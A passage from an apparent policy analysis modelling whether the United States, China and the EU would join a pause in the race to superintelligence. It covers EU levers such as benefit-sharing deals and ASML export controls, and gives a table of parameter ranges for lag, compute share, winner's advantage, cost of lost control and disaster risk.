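The EU has more useful options as an influence on the other two. If it helped negotiate an agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence, and this lowered W by 0.1 for both states, China's threshold for joining a pause would fall by about 0.4. If tighter controls on ASML's exports to China increased China's lag from seven months to ten, the American threshold for pausing alone would fall from 3.6 to 2.5, but China's threshold for joining would rise from 1.2 to 1.4. An embargo on both states would leave their compute ratio unchanged, and the model can't be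 used to estimate the value of the extra time because it doesn't represent the passage of time.

### Ranges for each bloc

"Measured" in the table means the range comes fairly directly from test scores or chip data. "Inferred" means the range requires several further assumptions or depends on what leaders say and do. "Guessed" means no good evidence favors one value in the range over another. The Δ ranges use σ = 0.1, and those based on months also assume a 12-month delay.

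| Parameter | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking lag | None (measured) | 5–9 months (measured) | 10–18 months (inferred) |
| Forward-looking lag | None (measured) | 7–14 months (inferred) | No estimate |
| Share of AI compute by location | About 72% (measured) | 7–13% (inferred) | 2–4% (inferred) |
| Distance from the leader, Δ, based on months | 0 | 0.06–0.18 (guessed) | 0.13–0.23 (guessed) |
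| Distance from the leader, Δ, based on compute | 0 | 0.17–0.23 (guessed) | 0.29–0.36 (guessed) |
| Winner's advantage, W | 0.6–1 (inferred) | 0.4–0.9 (inferred) | 0.3–0.6 (guessed) |
| Cost of lost control, C | 0.2–2 (inferred) | 0.3–1.5 (inferred) | 0.5–2 (guessed) |
| Risk of disaster if it races and wins | 5–30% (guessed) | 5–30% (guessed) | 5–30% (guessed) |
| Delay from full precautions | 2–60 months (guessed) | 2–60 months (guessed) | 2–60 months (guessed) |
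| Role of luck, σ | 0.1–0.2 (guessed) | 0.1–0.2 (guessed) | 0.1–0.2 (guessed) |
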